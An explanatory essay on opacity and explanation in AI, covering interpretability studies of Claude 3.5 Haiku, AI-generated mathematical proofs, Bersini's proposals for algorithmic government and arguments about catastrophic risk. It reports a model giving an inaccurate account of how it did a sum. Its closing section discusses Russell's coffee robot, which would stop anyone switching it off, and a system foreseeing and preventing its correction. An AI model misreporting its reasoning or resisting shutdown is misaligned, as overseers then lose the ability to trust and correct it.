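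Some invented figures show how this works. If a current of 2 amperes flows through a resistance of 10 ohms, Ohm's law predicts 2 × 10 = 20 volts. The meter reads 20.6. A network without any physics has to learn the whole relationship from examples, including the multiplication. An engineer who builds in the law uses

V = I × R + g

where V is the voltage, I the current, R the resistance and g the network's correction. The network then only has to learn the remaining 0.6 volts.

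A small remainder usually takes fewer examples to learn, and a person can also investigate it. If the correction grows as the circuit warms up, the cause may be heat. The resistance of copper rises by about 0.4% per degree, so a 3% excess would mean that the wire was seven or eight degrees warmer than the engineer assumed. If the correction is the same in every circuit, the engineer may have found that the meter reads high, a bias that a network trained on the raw readings would have absorbed. The method works badly when the built-in law doesn't apply. A diode, for example, doesn't obey Ohm's law, so the network would have to learn to undo what the engineer built in.

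Bersini argued that engineers already build more of their knowledge into neural networks than people think. Convolutional networks, long the standard choice for recognising images, pass small filters over every part of a picture. He said these filters came from years of experience with image processing, so such networks were not simple black boxes. He was half right, because engineers chose the sliding filters, which let a network recognise a cat in any corner of a photograph, but training sets the numbers inside them.

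Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, drew the opposite conclusion from the field's history. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into programs, which helps for a while, until general methods of search and learning overtake those programs as computers get faster. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The most striking is Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero was given the rules but no human games, and in 2017 won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

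A 2020 experiment at Google suggests when each of them is right. The researchers replaced the sliding filters with a more general design that had to learn how the parts of a picture relate. This design did worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on about 1.3 million pictures, but better when trained on around 300 million. Built-in knowledge is therefore most valuable where data are scarce, as they often are in laboratories and factories. But Sutton was writing about performance, and even if he is right in every case, the physicist with the cameras still has no explanation.

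### Inside a trained network

Bersini considered networks opaque, but he expected researchers to understand them better in time and to find "new objects of science" inside them. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a blog post about teaching the theory of computation, gives a less hopeful view. It says that for the most part people can only study a neural network's inputs and outputs.

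Interpretability research tries to do more. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a detailed study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models. They trained a second network to imitate the model's internal calculations using about 30 million features, many of which responded to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. For a given question, they drew a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. They then suppressed or strengthened the corresponding activity in the original model to check whether the answer changed as they expected from the diagram.

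The researchers found that the model used two parallel routes to add 36 and 59. One estimated the total at around 92. The other worked out only the last digit, a 5, from the 6 and the 9. Combining the two results gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the one. The researchers could show that this account was wrong because they had some evidence of what the model had actually done.

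The researchers also studied how the model wrote rhyming couplets. After a first line that ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, and it then wrote a line leading up to that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, it ended the line with "habit". In a test on 25 poems, they inserted a different word as the planned ending, and the model ended its line with that word in about 70% of the poems. These results show that the model can plan a line around its last word, which Bersini's picture of a parrot leaves out, though they give no reason to think that it feels anything about what it writes.

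These are the kind of explanations that Minsky and Chomsky demanded, with intermediate steps and causes that an experimenter can manipulate, but they are very incomplete. The researchers said that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the diagrams for those prompts left out much of the calculation. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also a small model, much less capable than those of late 2026.

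### A proof is easier to read than a network

AI can also contribute to science by producing an explanation while remaining opaque itself. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (November 2026), solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Suppose a company wants to connect four villages, and cables would cost 1 between A and B, 2 between B and C, 3 between A and C, and 4 between C and D. It can consider the links from cheapest to most expensive and skip any that closes a loop. It builds A–B and B–C, skips A–C because those villages are already connected, and builds C–D, for a total of 7.

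Sorting the links by cost takes more and more time per link as the network grows. A linear-time algorithm avoids this, taking about twice as long for a network twice as large. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers already had a linear-time method that used random choices. The best method without randomness took time proportional to n × α(n), where n is the size of the network and α grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. The new algorithm removes the α(n) factor. This may save no time in practice, and its value lies in helping people understand the problem.

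Aaronson quotes a statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Khanna, Putterman and Song checked them carefully, then simplified and clarified the argument. The physicist's network outputs only the next image, which gives colleagues no argument to simplify. Astra, by contrast, produced an argument that other people can follow, correct and teach, so computer science has gained the understanding that Bersini said physics would miss. Chomsky's complaint still applies in a narrower form, because the result doesn't explain how Astra, or a human mathematician, comes up with such ideas.

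A written proof can still be very hard to understand. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. The next day, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that some of the proofs came with certificates in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but that people had understood almost none of them. For the moment, mathematicians knew that the conjecture was true without knowing why, which is close to the physicist's position, except that they had a proof to study. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked Astra what one part of the construction achieved, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper.

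## Public decisions, accountability and catastrophic risk

Bersini's 2017 slides end by arguing that responsibility goes with accountability, so people must be able to open the "huge black box" of unconscious AI and understand why and how it decides. A family that has just lost its childcare benefit, for example, needs to know the reason straight away, because without it the family can hardly show that the decision was wrong.

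In an article from Université Laval (2025), the political scientist Steve Jacob recalls that the Dutch government had to resign in 2021 because its tax administration had used an algorithm that gave immigrants a higher fraud risk. Many parents had to pay back tens of thousands of euros in childcare benefits. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who checked the flagged applications were not told why the program had flagged them. Constantinidis (2025), in *Autorité des machines*, describes a similar problem in Belgium, where officials must be able to give reasons for their decisions but often know little about the algorithms behind them.

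Inspecting the program's rules would have exposed the Dutch problem sooner, but it would not have been enough to solve it. A rule that adds risk points for a foreign nationality is easy to understand but still unjust. Someone also needs the power to overrule the program and the duty to answer for what it does.

### AI as a last resort

In a 2023 talk, six years after those slides, Bersini was far more willing to hand decisions to machines. He presented AI as the last resort for a world too complex for human rulers alone, listing threats that included economic crises, inequality, climate change and terrorism. He described AI as an infallible doctor and a faultless driver, which is hard to reconcile with his calling deep learning a parrot in the same talk. He may have been exaggerating for a business audience.

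The process he envisions starts with collecting huge amounts of data, which engineers use to build models that predict what will happen. Programs then run those models to test possible policies, and an optimiser adjusts the most promising ones. In his last step, AI takes control of people's lives and steers them towards greater social harmony in a preserved and peaceful world.

In an invented example, 10,000 cars enter a city every morning and each loses six minutes in traffic, or 1,000 hours in total. A model predicts that each euro of toll will keep 1,000 cars away, and that the delay per car will fall in proportion to the number of cars. The program can simulate any toll, but it can't pick the best one until somebody decides how much to count the inconvenience to each person who gives up driving. The last two columns add that inconvenience to the delay, counting it first as six minutes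 per person and then as nine.

| Toll | Cars | Hours of delay | Total cost at six minutes | Total cost at nine minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| €2.50 | 7,500 | 563 | 813 | 938 |
| €5 | 5,000 | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |
| €10 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

At six minutes the best toll is €5, and at nine it is €2.50. Traffic data cannot show which figure is right, because that depends on how much one person's lost trip should count against another's delay. Using the same figure for everyone is also a choice, because it treats a nurse whose shift starts before the first bus like an office worker who lives next to a station.

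The prediction may also be wrong. If the city has never charged a toll, the model has no data on how drivers there respond to one. Still, no mayor could work out the effects of fifty possible tolls in her head. That complexity is a good reason to let programs predict and simulate, but a much weaker reason to let them decide which effects count as harmful.

### Barriers instead of fines

Bersini had explored a society run this way in *Big Brother is Driving You*, a short book published in January 2017. *Les algorithmes prennent-ils le pouvoir?* (2017), an issue of G Square, the magazine for ULB's engineering graduates, includes a description of the book. According to this description, nobody will be able to use public transport without paying or break a financial contract, and algorithms will prevent crime. It predicts that people will accept a "benevolent" Big Brother under the pressure of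 events, and raises the question of whether we really want this.

He was partly being provocative. In the same issue he announced a debate with Thomas Berns, a political philosopher at ULB, and said with a smile that he would needle him a little by arguing that we should entrust our fate to algorithms. But he did not raise the idea only for debate. In *La gouvernance algorithmique*, slides for a Senate presentation, Bersini (2018) again proposed a benevolent software Big Brother, whose tasks would include predictive policing. He described the resulting limits on freedom as accepted and good for everyone.

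In 2017, Berns planned to reply that the idea of government by algorithm can have an effect even if no such government exists. Though partly utopian, the idea makes people more confident in the statistical methods that already organise much of their behaviour, and so helps to legitimise those methods.

The book's description also says that deprivation will replace punishment. An inspector fines a passenger caught without a ticket, whereas a barrier that opens only for valid tickets keeps him off the train. The barrier is cheaper and treats everyone alike. However, the passenger can appeal against a fine and explain that his card was faulty or that he was running away from an attacker, but if a barrier stops him, he will miss the train before anyone hears his complaint.

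Self-enforcing contracts have the same weakness. Charles Cuvelliez, who teaches cybersecurity at ULB's engineering school, gave G Square an example from 2016. After a coding error, somebody diverted $60 million from a blockchain, a shared ledger that carries out transactions without a bank or notary. Nobody owned the ledger, so nobody was responsible, and the only solution was to create a new one. Cuvelliez still admired the technology.

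By February 2023, Bersini was distinguishing algorithms that advise people from those that constrain them, according to Erraji's summary of his talk that month, *Hugues Bersini, Algocratie* (2023). The same program can do either. *Coding the future of planetary governance*, the Merode's announcement of a talk he was to give at the Brussels club in December 2025, mentions "algorithmically managed personal carbon accounts". Suppose each person may cause five tonnes of emissions a year, and someone who has used 4.6 wants to book a flight that will add one more. An advisory account would warn her that she will exceed her budget by 0.6 tonnes, while a constraining one would refuse the booking, even if she were flying to her father's funeral.

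Each of these programs does only one small job, such as opening a station barrier, enforcing a contract or checking a carbon account. But if together they decide whether a person may travel, fly or borrow money, they govern much of that person's life.

### Citizens as programmers

Bersini responds to the fear of a software Big Brother by proposing that citizens help write the software. He calls this project CitiCode, and Erraji reports that it is meant to make algorithms more legitimate and prevent their misuse. Bersini calls government by algorithm "algocracy". In the subtitle of his book on the subject, *Algocratie* (Bersini, 2023), he asks whether we are going to give power to algorithms.

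In *L'État Sous Algorithme*, Bertolucci uses "algocracy" in almost the opposite sense, to mean a gradual takeover of public institutions by technical systems that private companies steer. He considers it faster and broader than New Public Management, the earlier movement to run public services like businesses. CitiCode would give citizens a say in the rules, but a city that rents its models from a private company would still depend on that company for the predictions.

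The work of FARI, the Brussels institute Bersini helped create, is much more modest than his talk of a last resort. According to the European Commission, FARI is an independent non-profit initiative led by Brussels's French-speaking and Dutch-speaking universities, with €9.91 million in European funding. In 2022 it completed four pilot projects on simpler administration, animal welfare, employment and an AI strategy for Brussels. Its test centre is also working on a digital twin, a computer model that imitates a real place or system. Such a model can cover the first three steps of Bersini's mechanism and leave the decision to people.

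FARI also takes part in a European project to train people who help others with digital services. According to FARI's *Digital inclusion workers invited to take part in algorithm literacy survey*, the project aims for transparency through clear explanation as well as access to the code. This is a sensible addition to CitiCode, since most citizens can't read code. In a FARI citizens' journal, one participant recalls dismissing AI as a scientists' whim and "techno-solutionism", the belief that technology can fix social problems. The participant began to see it differently after someone explained that algorithms could help citizens with everyday affairs.

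Bersini's demand for an open box and his hope for government by algorithm are compatible as long as people write the rules and officials can set them aside. In the toll example, citizens could vote on whether a lost trip should count as six minutes or nine without knowing anything about neural networks. The two positions conflict when a trained network both makes the predictions and chooses the policy, because citizens then have no rule to read or amend. Bersini doesn't resolve this conflict in his 2023 talk. He tells his audience to distrust unconscious AI, then turns for rescue to an AI that needs enormous amounts of data, which by his own definition is mostly the unconscious kind.

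### Danger without understanding

At the end of the 2023 talk, Bersini says that the era of computer superintelligence and connected devices is threatened with extinction. The threats he lists are climate change, economic crises and the like, not AI, and he urges young programmers to use AI against them quickly. In 2018 he listed "superintelligent" computing as an opportunity. Neither the 2017 slides nor the 2023 talk discusses whether AI could wipe out humanity or whether companies should pause its development, so they don't show that he is sceptical of existential risk.

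Marco Dorigo, who leads the IRIDIA laboratory with Bersini, signed an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Dorigo signed it because he considers AI potentially dangerous if nobody controls it, but he told Ruidant (2023), in *Fascinante, l'IA va bouleverser la recherche et la société !*, that he did not think blocking AI was the best approach. He wanted the letter to alert the press, and through it politicians and the public. He thought AI would advance anyway, and that the main question was whether society should let it do so without any control. He expected international agreement on that question to be hard to reach.

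The Dutch algorithm did great harm without understanding anything about families. This suggests that machines can be dangerous even if the arguments that they lack understanding are right. Someone who disagrees could answer that people did the harm with a bad tool, and that a machine would need real understanding to threaten humanity by itself.

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, replies that competence at the wrong objective is enough to make a machine dangerous. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he imagines a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Even without any fear of death or dislike of people, the robot has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. Russell has also pointed out that an optimiser often pushes whatever its objective leaves out to an extreme. If the city told the toll program only to minimise delay,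 it would choose €10, which empties the road.

The city can cancel a bad toll the next morning, but a far more capable system might foresee the correction and prevent it, as the coffee robot would. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) uses "cognitive indifference" to describe a superintelligence that optimises the planet's resources without regard for humanity's existence.

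The argument that machines aren't dangerous because they don't understand anything uses "understanding" in two senses. If the word means conscious experience, a machine can plan and resist correction without it. If it means keeping track of facts and using them to choose actions, a dangerous machine would need a lot of it, but existing programs already have some. Searle's argument, even if sound, therefore doesn't rule out the danger, though Russell's reply doesn't prove that anyone will build a machine capable enough to escape correction.

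The Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio told the news agency AFP in September 2026 that people are already losing control of AI, and he called for safeguards (Boursorama, *"On perd le contrôle", met en garde le pionnier de l'IA*, 2026). He also described the issue as international, so those safeguards would need the kind of agreement between countries that Dorigo expected to be hard to reach.
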